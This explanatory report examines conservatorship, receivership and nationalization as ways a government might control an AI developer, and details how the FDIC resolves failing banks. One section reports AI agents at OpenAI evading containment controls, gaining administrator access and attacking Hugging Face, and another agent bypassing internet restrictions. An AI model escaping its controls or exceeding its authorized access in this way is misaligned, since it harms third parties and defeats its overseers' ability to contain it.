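# Conservatorship and receivership as temporary alternatives to nationalizing an AI developer

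## What are conservatorship, receivership and nationalization?

Conservatorship and receivership are legal procedures in which an appointed official takes over running a company without the state buying it. A conservator runs the company to preserve it and restore it to health. A receiver takes it over to sell it, split it or wind it up, and to pay its creditors. Nationalization is the lasting transfer of a company's ownership to the state.

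In the United States, the best-known uses of conservatorship and receivership are in finance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, acts as receiver when a bank fails. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has been conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008. State courts also appoint receivers for ordinary companies, usually at the request of a creditor or shareholder.

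Writers on AI policy have recently asked whether a government might want control of an AI developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains and runs the most capable AI models. They mostly discuss this as nationalization. But a government that wants control only during an emergency could use the financial cases as a model instead. Temporary control here means conservatorship, receivership and any other takeover of a company's management that is supposed to end.

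### Telling the forms apart

These arrangements differ in who holds legal title to the company, who manages it, for what purpose, for how long, and what happens to its shareholders and creditors.

A company owns its assets, while shareholders own the company. The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* provides that when FHFA becomes conservator or receiver, it immediately succeeds to all the "rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of the company and of its stockholders, officers and directors. In practice, FHFA acts in the company's name with the company's property, and the state need not own any shares, even though the wording sounds like ownership. The U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds* gives the FDIC powers over banks in almost the same wording.

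The shareholders' position shows the difference. FHFA's *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008), issued as the agency took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said their stock would continue to trade and holders would keep whatever financial value the market gave it. Stockholders' powers were suspended until the conservatorship ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* records that votes and dividends stopped and both chief executives lost their jobs. Creditors could still expect to be paid in the normal course of business.

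A conservator's purpose limits how it may use its powers. Congress authorized FHFA as conservator to put the company in a sound and solvent condition, carry on its business and conserve its property. FHFA read this to mean that a conservator cannot decide to liquidate the company. A conservator can leave daily work to the existing management, as FHFA said it would. The rescue also needs funding. FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae Freddie Conservatorships* credits the Treasury's promises of money with keeping both firms out of receivership.

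A receiver may at first have the same control as a conservator, but uses it for a different purpose. Under the U.S. Code, FHFA as receiver must place the company in liquidation, either by selling assets or by moving them to a temporary successor company. (The corresponding text for banks uses "may" instead of "shall".) The receiver's appointment ends the rights of stockholders and creditors against the company, except their right to payment. Creditors are then paid by rank. Under the order in FDIC's (2025) handbook on failed banks, each class must receive full payment before the next gets anything, and shareholders come last.

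A receiver can keep a business running even as the company that owned it ceases to exist. For example, the FDIC can charter a bridge bank, a temporary bank that runs a failed bank's business until a buyer appears. Receivership can also follow conservatorship. If FHFA's director appoints the agency receiver of a company already in conservatorship, the conservatorship ends immediately.

Unlike conservatorship or receivership, nationalization makes the state the owner, through acquiring the company's shares or sometimes its assets directly. The state then chooses the managers, can run the company for any lawful public purpose, and doesn't have to return it to private ownership. Former owners have a claim to compensation, which the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property. Creditors usually keep their claims on the company.

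People often use "nationalization" more loosely. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls. It uses "soft nationalization" for arrangements in which AI developers stay private but give officials early access to models and a say over their release. It argues that the important question is who decides on custody, access and release. This is a good reason to pay attention to management, but calling every such arrangement nationalization would blur the difference between a company the state owns and one it only pressures.

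### Loans, stakes, trustees and regulators

Governments have milder ways of involving themselves in a company. A bailout loan leaves the owners and managers in place, subject to the lender's conditions. The state may ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so that taxpayers gain if the company recovers. Chrysler's rescue in 1980 worked like this, and the government sold its warrants at a profit in 1983, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

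A minority equity stake makes the state a part owner of a company but gives it little control. In August 2025, for example, the Trump administration took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, with the company's consent. A conservator, by contrast, controls a company without owning shares in it. The "golden share" that the administration obtained in U.S. Steel falls somewhere between the two. According to Lawfare, it reportedly gives the government a perpetual say in particular decisions, such as moving the company abroad or cutting planned investment, while private managers run everything else.

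A bankruptcy trustee most resembles a receiver. The FDIC describes their powers as similar and says the main difference is the role of the courts. A bankruptcy judge supervises the trustee and decides which claims to allow. The FDIC as receiver decides claims itself, and courts can review its decisions only in limited circumstances and cannot order it to stop a sale. In a bankruptcy meant to reorganize a company, there is often no trustee, and the existing managers stay on under court supervision. Bankruptcy exists mainly to settle debts, so it is poorly suited to a company that can pay its bills but worries the government for some other reason.

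Ordinary regulation leaves a company's ownership and management in place and limits what its managers may do. Regulation can continue during temporary control. The FDIC runs a bank in its conservatorship, but the bank's usual agency still supervises it. FHFA is both regulator and conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and as conservator it takes direction from no other agency.

| Form | Who owns the shares | Who manages | Purpose | How long | Shareholders and creditors |
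|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatorship | Existing shareholders | Conservator, often through existing staff | Restore the company to health | Until restored or passed to a receiver; there may be no deadline | Shareholders keep stock but lose votes; creditors normally paid on time |
| Receivership | Existing shareholders, with only a claim to payment | Receiver | Sell, split or wind up | Until assets and claims are dealt with | Creditors paid by rank; shareholders last, often nothing |
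| Nationalization | The state | Managers the state chooses | Any lawful public purpose | No planned end | Owners compensated; creditors usually keep their claims |
| Bailout loan | Existing shareholders | Existing managers, under conditions | Cover a shortage of cash | Until repayment | Possible dilution through warrants; the state joins the creditors |
| Minority stake | Mostly private holders | Existing managers | Support an industry or share in gains | Until the state sells | Usually dilution; creditors unaffected |
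| Bankruptcy trustee | Existing shareholders | Trustee, under a court | Settle debts | Until the case closes | Creditors paid by rank; shareholders last |
| Ordinary regulation | Existing shareholders | Existing managers | Limit harm to others | As long as the rules stand | Rights unchanged |

### Two hard cases

FHFA became conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on September 6, 2008, and still listed both as in conservatorship in June 2026, a long time for a temporary measure. It said at the start that it could not give an exact time frame, and Congress had set no deadline. Ownership is also unclear, because private investors own the common stock, but the Treasury owns a senior class of preferred stock and holds warrants for 79.9 percent of the common.

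Krimminger and Calabria (2015), in *The Conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, argued that the arrangement had become a conservatorship in name only. Both had worked on the 2008 statute, Krimminger at the FDIC and Calabria as a Senate aide. In their account, Congress copied the rules for banks, under which a conservator was supposed to rehabilitate the firm fairly soon or hand it to a receiver. They wrote that FHFA had done neither and had turned the companies into instruments of housing policy and a source of revenue for the Treasury. Their evidence on what the drafters intended deserves weight, though a time limit that the drafters intended but left out of the statute is hard to enforce.

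Courts have addressed a narrower form of the question, whether Fannie Mae under FHFA counts as part of the government and so must respect constitutional rights such as free speech. Under the test from the 1995 Supreme Court case *Lebron*, as the WBK Firm's *1st Circuit Holds Fannie and Freddie Are Not Government Actors* summarizes it, the government must have created the corporation by special law to further governmental objectives, and must keep permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that the conservatorship did not give the government permanent control. The First Circuit agreed, because FHFA's authority extended only to reorganizing, rehabilitating or winding up the companies. On this reasoning, control with a limited legal purpose is temporary, however many years it lasts.

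A law review comment, *Are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac State Actors?*, disagrees, arguing that indefinite control should be enough to make a company a state actor. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes*, a blog post on the same employee's lawsuit, goes further and doubts that temporary and permanent control differ in deciding this.

Conservatorship is probably still the most defensible classification for the two firms, because private ownership survives in law and the government could stop managing them without first selling them. But outsiders can infer very little from this classification about when, or whether, the government will do so.

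A government may own 79.9 percent of a company but plan to sell its stake, roughly as the United States did with the insurer AIG after rescuing it in 2008. Since nationalization means a *lasting* transfer, this seems better described as temporary control through ownership, despite the government's large majority stake, as long as the plan to sell is believable. The old shareholders also keep 20.1 percent and would gain from a recovery, and creditors are paid on time.

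A later administration can drop a plan that is only a policy, but Congress can make it firmer by writing an expiry date into law. It did this with the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 program under which the government bought stakes in banks and carmakers, and Lawfare notes that the government later sold those stakes. The government was out of AIG in about four years, while the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which left ownership in private hands, has lasted more than four times as long.

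### What an AI developer consists of

Banks and mortgage companies mostly own financial claims, such as loans and securities. An AI developer owns comparatively few of these. Its central asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers produce them by running vast amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, often for months. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A government could therefore control the company completely and still not be the only party with the weights.

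The company also needs compute, the chips and data centers on which it trains and runs its models. Google, Meta and xAI build much of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of theirs under contract from cloud providers, so an official who took over either company would acquire its rights and obligations under those contracts but would not own the data centers. The Cairo Review lists chip purchases and energy deals among the other arrangements that tie the leading developers to outside firms.

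A fairly small group of researchers and engineers knows how an AI developer's current models work and how to train the next ones, and much of that knowledge is not written down. A conservator takes over the developer's rights as their employer, which do not include the right to stop them from resigning.

Customers include individuals who subscribe to a chat assistant and companies that build products on a model and pay for each use. Governments are customers too. Anthropic, for example, had put its Claude models into classified systems before its early 2026 dispute with the US Department of War over military use.

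Finally, an AI developer relies on investors' money because it must pay for chips and training well before the resulting model earns anything. Some of the largest investors are also suppliers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. In a receivership, where creditors rank ahead of shareholders, such a company could be both.

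## Why might a government take temporary control of an AI developer?

A government might step in because an AI developer has run out of money, because its systems cause or threaten serious harm that it cannot or will not contain, or because its owners or managers defy the state or abuse their power. These problems call for different kinds of control. A company that cannot pay its debts needs someone to deal with its creditors and keep its services running, which is roughly a receiver's job. A well-funded company with a dangerous system needs someone with the authority to stop the system. If the owners or managers are the problem, replacing them may be enough.

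### When the money runs out

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels obliged to rescue it. The law professor Kevin Frazier applied the phrase to AI companies in *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario as AI labs*, published in West Hawaii Today in October 2024. He argued that businesses and public services were adopting AI models so quickly that the public would probably end up paying if a leading developer failed. He wanted public services to avoid relying on any one model and to keep procedures that work without AI.

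The question became political in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, a remark she soon took back. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout and said that other developers would replace any that failed. A few weeks later, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sacks wrote that AI investment made up half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. These statements are compatible, because a government could let one developer fail and still feel that it had to rescue the industry.

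Revenue at the leading developers grew very quickly in 2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $47 billion in May, about 47 times its level in early 2025, and reported that the company was heading for its first profitable quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). Other developers were further from profit. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and that xAI had lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

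The developers have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, in a sale priced at $81.3 billion, the largest on record. By then it had promised to spend about $900 billion, according to *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), a column hostile to the company. A draft prospectus that Reuters saw earlier gave a lower figure, at least $518 billion on computing over about ten years. The company could not cancel about 80 percent of that, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. With obligations like these, a developer could fail while its revenue was still growing if that growth was slower than planned. It could also become unable to raise money for reasons unrelated to revenue. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would put off its own share sale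 over safety issues, according to Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*.

So far the clearest signs of distress are at companies that build and rent out data centers. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (late November 2026), Horowitz cited a Reuters report on CoreWeave, a cloud provider with about $50 billion of debt. Insuring that debt against default had come to cost about 13 percent of the insured amount per year. Horowitz also cited the International Monetary Fund's count of fourteen deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another, with roughly $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt. If a company like CoreWeave failed first, the losses would reach the developers from outside, and taking control of a developer would not fix the cause.

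The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, opposes any bailout. It observes that supporters of past bailouts usually claimed that the company was too important to lose and deserved help. It argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the US economy, and that its collapse would not spread through the financial system as bank failures do. It adds that rescues encourage companies to take the risks that lead to the next crisis. The argument about contagion is fairly persuasive, because a fall in share prices makes people poorer but does not stop them from making payments or withdrawing their savings. The argument about strategic importance is much weaker, since the armed forces already use AI models.

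A rescue may be politically impossible. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht notes that the US government saved the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 for their jobs and Lockheed in 1971 for its military value. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a crash would suggest that AI mattered less than its supporters had claimed. Other companies could also use the chips and data centers. But Leicht doubts that officials could let OpenAI fail and keep the rest of the industry healthy, because so many other companies have deals with it.

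He also thinks OpenAI gains from merely seeming too big to fail, since investors and foreign governments feel safer signing contracts with it. A law on temporary control could have the same effect. The effect would be weaker with receivership than with conservatorship, because shareholders in a receivership usually lose everything.

By October 2026, House progressives led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters had drafted, but not yet introduced, a resolution against giving funds or exceptional regulatory help to companies facing insolvency because of stress in the AI market, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. If Congress adopted that position, conservatorship would hardly be possible for a developer that was short of cash, because the developer would have nothing like the Treasury's support for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

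That leaves bankruptcy as the obvious starting point, and the case for a special procedure depends on what bankruptcy would handle badly. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal for a new federal law from the policy group New Consensus, warns that a bankrupt developer might sell its model weights to a foreign rival or its users' personal data to advertisers. It also warns that a liquidation could cut off hospitals, banks and government agencies that depend on the developer's models. A court or regulator could attach conditions to the sales. Keeping the service on is harder, because running the models costs money every day and a bankrupt developer may have none. The best fit for a developer's bankruptcy seems to be a receiver backed by a fund and able to set up a temporary successor company, much as the FDIC sets up a bridge bank.

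### Harm the developer cannot or will not contain

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), the models got around the controls, gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and developer tools. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and reported that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

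The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). It is hard to see what a conservator could have done in those nine days, because nobody had a reason to appoint one, and one already in place would have relied on the same logs and engineers as OpenAI's managers.

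After that, OpenAI repeatedly stopped its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On September 20 an agent in another training run bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, as Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

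OpenAI was willing to contain its systems but had not managed to do so reliably, since a second agent got out about ten weeks after the first attack. A new manager would probably not have changed that. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could stop AI work at a private company, argues more generally that institutional control depends on technical control. An official with full legal authority over a company cannot stop a system that the company's engineers do not know how to stop.

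A conservator, however, could have decided independently when to resume training. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). That left the company judging its own readiness while the delay cost it money. Common Dreams' October article on the public offerings similarly argues that Anthropic's fixed computing bills and quarterly reports to shareholders would give it a strong incentive against any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommended. An official with no shares in the company would feel less of this pressure.

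The case for a conservator is stronger if the managers refuse to act. *Who Can Say No?* argues that private contracts can supervise willing developers but will not hold one that would have to stop years of work. Such a company could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself, or move the work to another country. The paper suggests a statute with licenses, compulsory reporting and sanctions, which is ordinary regulation and needs no takeover. Such regulation works well for prohibiting conduct, but containing a system that has already escaped takes active work, such as searching servers, cancelling passwords and warning victims. Managers who don't want to do this work will do it badly, so a government may need to run the company for a while.

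This is a narrow set of cases, and officials have milder tools. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes how, in June 2026, the US government got two developers to restrict new models on security grounds without taking over either company. A conservator appointed for safety reasons would also need different instructions from those given to FHFA, because it might have to withdraw the developer's best-selling product or delete a model that cost billions to train.

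A harmful incident can also leave a developer short of money. The RedState article suggests that damages from one catastrophe could destroy the company responsible, which would give its executives a reason to seek an arrangement with the government beforehand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, but its author thinks that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could devastate the whole industry.

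A proposal in Lawfare would deal with unpayable damages without a takeover. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. The proposal is modeled on the FDIC, which uses risk-based formulas to charge banks. By contrast, on November 12, 2026, the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, which Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer regard as a hidden bailout of AI developers in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. If victims cannot sue, developers have less reason to prevent harm, which somewhat strengthens the argument for direct government control.

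### Defiance and abuse of power

This trigger is the hardest to define. It would clearly cover a developer that ignored a court order, hid a dangerous model from inspectors, or let its chief executive use the company's systems against rivals or public officials. There seems to be no public case like this yet. The Cairo Review opens its article on nationalization with the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic over military use, but in that dispute a supplier refused a customer's terms. Companies are normally free to refuse a sale, and a law that treated refusal as defiance would let the government take over any developer that bargained too hard.

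If an AI developer's managers break the law, the appropriate form of temporary control is a conservatorship that removes them. Unlike a fine, a conservatorship puts someone else in charge of the company's decisions, who can block an attempt to restructure the company or move it abroad. But courts can often deal with the individuals responsible, by injunction or prosecution, without anyone taking over the company.

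It is also unclear when such control should end. Supervisors can check whether a bank has enough capital again, but there is no comparable measure of whether a company has become obedient enough. A government that wanted to keep control could therefore always say that the problem remained.

The US government already pressures companies' managers without any such law. According to Horowitz, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, and the board reinstated him after pressure from President Trump. Horowitz also cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act on the board. That act lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A formal procedure with written grounds and judicial review might restrain such pressure, though it would also give a president a stronger tool.

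### Proposals for public ownership

New Consensus has written the most detailed plan for taking over an AI developer. The plan would create an agency called FDIC-Tech and a council made up of the heads of FDIC-Tech, the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the federal cybersecurity agency. The council would designate some companies as "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" based on their size, how much hospitals, banks, energy companies and government offices depended on their services, whether anyone else could provide those services, and how closely the services were connected to the financial system.

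A designated company that was failing or likely to fail would go into a federal conservatorship, which New Consensus compares to that of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The conservator would keep services running for the public, even at creditors' expense. FDIC-Tech could remove the managers, operate the company through a temporary successor, and freeze its code, data and model weights, overriding any contract that required deleting them. The government would then take over the senior debt and all the shares.

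The conservatorship would be temporary, but it could end only in nationalization, not in a return to private owners. A failed developer would become a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with scientists, civil society groups, officials and staff on its board. Failed cloud companies would become public utilities that sold computing at regulated prices.

New Consensus defends this in the part of the plan that deals with banks, arguing that the state is not expropriating anyone because shares in a bank that has reached FDIC receivership are already worthless. That argument works for an insolvent company but not for one that is only "likely to fail", whose shares may still be worth a good deal. The plan also does not make clear who would decide that a company is likely to fail.

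The plan's rule for valuing companies raises a similar problem. Any price would include the liquidation value of buildings, chips and other physical assets, plus patents and software that had already earned revenue, minus the company's debts. It would exclude goodwill and expected future income, so a newly trained model that had earned nothing would be valued at zero, even though it might be the company's most valuable asset. New Consensus also says in one place that shareholders would get nothing, but in another it provides for buying out any value left in their shares.

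New Consensus proposes that the industry pay for this through a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, and through risk-based premiums from designated companies, modeled on those banks pay the FDIC. It estimates that a parallel charge on the largest banks would raise $15 to 20 billion a year but gives no figure for the AI levies. Even if the AI levies raised as much, they would take more than 25 years to match the computing commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus. A conservator might renegotiate many of those commitments, but the claim that taxpayers would pay nothing looks optimistic.

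In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose splitting each company in two if it fails. Its research would go to public labs overseen by Congress, and its computing to something like a local water or power utility. They argue that failure is likely because new models lose their value within months, rival models are much alike, and open models that anyone can download for free are only a few months behind.

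Investors had not rejected these companies by late 2026, as the size of Anthropic's share sale showed. And if the leading models are interchangeable and nearly free, as the proposal claims, customers can switch when one developer fails, and the state has little need to own it. The proposal makes more sense as a way to preserve research teams, but it would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let unhappy staff leave. New Consensus would pay something closer to private salaries, which seems wiser for a company whose knowledge is mostly in its employees' heads.

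Other proposals would have the state own part of a healthy company. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take board seats and pay dividends to the public. Days later, Lichtenberg reports, President Trump said government stakes in AI companies could make the American people partners and would be "a beautiful thing".

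Altman had been pitching a milder version to the administration since 2025, according to Quartz. Companies would donate shares to a public wealth fund that paid its returns to citizens. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that a 5 percent stake from each leading developer was under discussion by July 2026.

*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes ways of owning AI companies that share the gains from ways that strengthen public oversight. A 5 percent stake would share the gains but add very little oversight, because it would not let the government stop a training run or replace a chief executive. The senator's 50 percent stake would come close to giving the government control, but the government would have it even when there was no emergency.

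Critics have called such stakes a disguised bailout, which seems wrong as long as companies donate the shares but would become right if the government later felt it had to protect its investment. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants terms that rule out an automatic rescue. He would also have companies that receive public support promise to keep critical public services running, and leave copies of safety documents or essential model infrastructure with a third party. These two conditions would be just as useful to a receiver or conservator.

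The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all of these ideas, including small stakes. It argues that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches succeed, that companies would compete for political favor, that the United States would lose its lead in AI, and that the government would gain influence over what models tell people. Its best evidence is the government's special share in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A conservator would have far more power than that share gives, so political interference is also a concern with temporary control. Harm to innovation is less of a concern if control lasts a few months, because rival developers would carry on as before.

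| Proposal | What would set it off | What the state would get | Would it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Consensus | A designated company is failing or likely to fail | A conservatorship, then all the shares | The conservatorship would; public ownership would not |
| Schneier and Sanders | Investors give up on OpenAI or Anthropic | The whole company, as public labs and utilities | No |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Nothing in particular; it covers the largest AI companies | Half the stock, with votes and board seats | No |
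| OpenAI's reported offer | Nothing in particular; companies would donate shares | 5 percent of each leading developer | No planned end |

As of December 2026, no public proposal for a temporary conservatorship of an AI developer seems to spell out who would appoint the conservator and on what evidence, who would fund it, and how the company would return to its owners or pass to a buyer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from how regulators oversee the banking system as a whole and proposes expiry dates and oversight boards for the state's powers to demand reports, but it is about supervising the industry.

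The gap may exist partly because most people who want the state to take over a developer want a lasting change in who owns AI, while a successful conservatorship would return the company to its owners. Opponents such as R Street object even to small government stakes, so they have no reason to design a stronger form of control.

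## How does the FDIC take over a failing bank?

New Consensus borrowed the name and much of the design of its proposed technology agency from the FDIC, which has dealt with thousands of failed banks since Congress created it in 1933. The FDIC typically takes over a bank on a Friday evening, and the branches open on Monday under another bank's name. Customers notice only that weekend, but the FDIC has usually spent weeks beforehand secretly valuing the bank and looking for a buyer, and it may spend years afterwards selling leftover assets and paying creditors.

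### Warnings and a secret auction

A US bank operates under a charter, a license from either the federal Comptroller of the Currency or a state banking department. The authority that granted the charter normally decides when to close the bank. Supervisors pay particular attention to capital, roughly the value of what a bank owns minus what it owes. According to the FDIC's handbook, a bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity (capital without items such as goodwill) falls to 2 percent of its total assets. The authorities must then generally close it within 90 days.

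A bank can also fail with a fair amount of capital on paper if it runs out of cash to meet withdrawals. Since 1991 the FDIC has also been able to close a bank on its own authority for certain misconduct, including concealing records and willfully violating a supervisor's order. So a bank's owners can already lose their company for defying a regulator. Concealing records is a fairly specific offense, but the grounds also include operating in an "unsafe or unsound manner", which leaves the regulator a lot of room for judgment.

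When the chartering authority expects a bank to fail, it notifies the FDIC, which usually sends staff to the bank to explain the process to the board of directors and ask it to let potential bidders inspect the books. Independent valuers sort the bank's assets into groups, such as home loans and commercial property loans, and examine a sample from each group. They use the samples to estimate what all the assets would sell for now and how much the receiver would lose by holding them to maturity.

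The FDIC then approaches potential buyers, mostly healthy banks whose regulators have cleared them to bid. Bidders sign a confidentiality agreement and study the failing bank's records on a secure website. Secrecy is important because depositors who heard about the auction would probably withdraw their money and bring on the failure early. The bank's managers can meanwhile keep looking for new investors, and the FDIC calls off the sale if they find some. Ideally, bidders submit sealed bids one to two weeks before the planned closing. The process generally takes 90 days or less when the bank is short of capital, and far less when customers are already withdrawing their money.

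### The least-cost test

Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC must resolve a failing bank by whichever method costs the deposit insurance fund least. It compares every bid with the cost of paying the insured depositors and liquidating the bank, and it must keep a written record of its assumptions for at least five years.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $95 million, of which $80 million is insured, and its assets would bring in $76 million after expenses. All depositors rank equally, and the FDIC takes the place of the insured ones after paying them, so the FDIC and the uninsured depositors each recover 80 cents on the dollar. The FDIC's insurance fund loses $16 million and the uninsured depositors lose $3 million.

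Now suppose that a healthy bank offers to take over all the assets and deposits if the FDIC pays it $14 million. That is cheaper for the fund than liquidation, so the FDIC accepts, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. If the bidder wanted $18 million, the FDIC would have to refuse, even though the total loss in a liquidation would be $19 million, because the uninsured depositors would bear $3 million of that loss and the fund only $16 million.

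The test protects the insurance fund but doesn't account for harm to customers or the wider economy. Congress therefore allowed an exception when following the test would seriously damage the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. The secretary must notify Congress within three days, and Congress's audit office reviews the decision. The FDIC must recover any resulting loss through a special charge on banks.

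### The closing weekend

The chartering authority closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The bank's directors often consent, and under the U.S. Code they are not liable to shareholders or creditors for consenting in good faith. FDIC staff take custody of the buildings and records, bring the accounts up to date, and divide the balance sheet between the buyer and the receivership.

The buyer usually takes over the deposits along with some or nearly all of the assets, and the FDIC pays cash to cover any gap. When the assets are hard to value, the FDIC may also agree to share future losses on them. Buyers with these agreements during the last financial crisis bore 20 percent or more of the credit losses, depending on their bids. Loss sharing tends to raise bids and gives the FDIC some of the gain if asset prices recover, but it adds administrative work for both sides for as long as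 the agreement lasts.

If no bid would cost the FDIC less than liquidation, it pays each insured depositor up to $250,000 per type of account, generally on the next business day, and liquidates the bank.

If the FDIC needs more time to find a buyer, it can set up a bridge bank. The FDIC removes the failed bank's directors and any executives who contributed to the failure, and appoints a new board of five to ten people. The bridge bank needs no capital of its own, because the FDIC can supply its operating money. It is not legally a government agency, and working for it does not make someone a federal employee. This probably makes it easier to keep existing staff on their old terms.

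A bridge bank lasts for two years, and the FDIC can extend this by one year up to three times. If nobody has bought it by then, the FDIC must start dissolving it.

### Claims and the wind-up

The receivership keeps whatever the buyer or the bridge bank did not take, including most of the lawsuits and unpaid bills. The receiver publishes a notice giving creditors at least 90 days to file claims, though depositors need not file. It then has 180 days to accept or reject each claim. A creditor who is rejected or gets no answer has 60 days to sue, and a court considers the claim afresh.

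The receiver pays creditors in installments as it sells assets. Uninsured depositors sometimes get part of their money soon after the failure, based on an estimate of what the assets will bring in. Suppliers and other general creditors rank behind all depositors and typically get nothing. A creditor is entitled to no more than a liquidation would have paid, so keeping a bank open through a bridge bank doesn't increase what the FDIC owes. The FDIC may pay selected creditors extra to reduce its own losses, without having to pay the others more. This power would be useful to any receiver that depends on a particular supplier.

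The buyer and the FDIC have up to 364 days to settle corrections to the books. The receivership ends only after the receiver sells the remaining assets and makes a final payment, which can take years.

### The legal powers that make it fast

The receiver takes over the rights of shareholders, directors and officers when it is appointed, so it can sell the bank without a shareholder vote. It can also transfer assets and debts to a buyer without the consent of the other parties to the contracts. An ordinary merger usually requires months of votes and negotiations over such consents. If the buyer is another bank, that bank's federal regulator must approve the transfer.

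The receiver can also cancel contracts it considers burdensome if doing so helps it wind up the bank in an orderly way. It must decide within a reasonable time, usually about 180 days. The other party can claim compensation for direct losses but not for lost profits. For example, if the receiver cancels an office lease with eight years left to run, the landlord can claim rent up to the date the cancellation takes effect, but nothing for the remaining years.

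The receiver can also hold the other parties to contracts it wants to keep. Many commercial contracts allow a party to leave if the company becomes insolvent or goes into receivership, but such clauses have no force against the FDIC. For the first 90 days, a party generally cannot terminate a contract over an earlier default without the receiver's consent. The receiver can also obtain a 90-day pause in lawsuits involving the bank. For a conservator, both periods are 45 days. Some financial contracts, such as derivatives, have separate rules because a long delay in settling them could spread losses to other firms.

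The bank's main recourse is a lawsuit to remove the FDIC, which it must file within 30 days of the appointment. It has only 20 days if the Comptroller appoints a conservator, which the U.S. Code's *Appointment of conservator* allows without prior notice or a hearing. Courts generally cannot stop the FDIC in the meantime, whether it is acting as receiver or conservator. A buyer may have owned the business for weeks by the time a judge rules, so the original owners may not get it back even if the bank wins.

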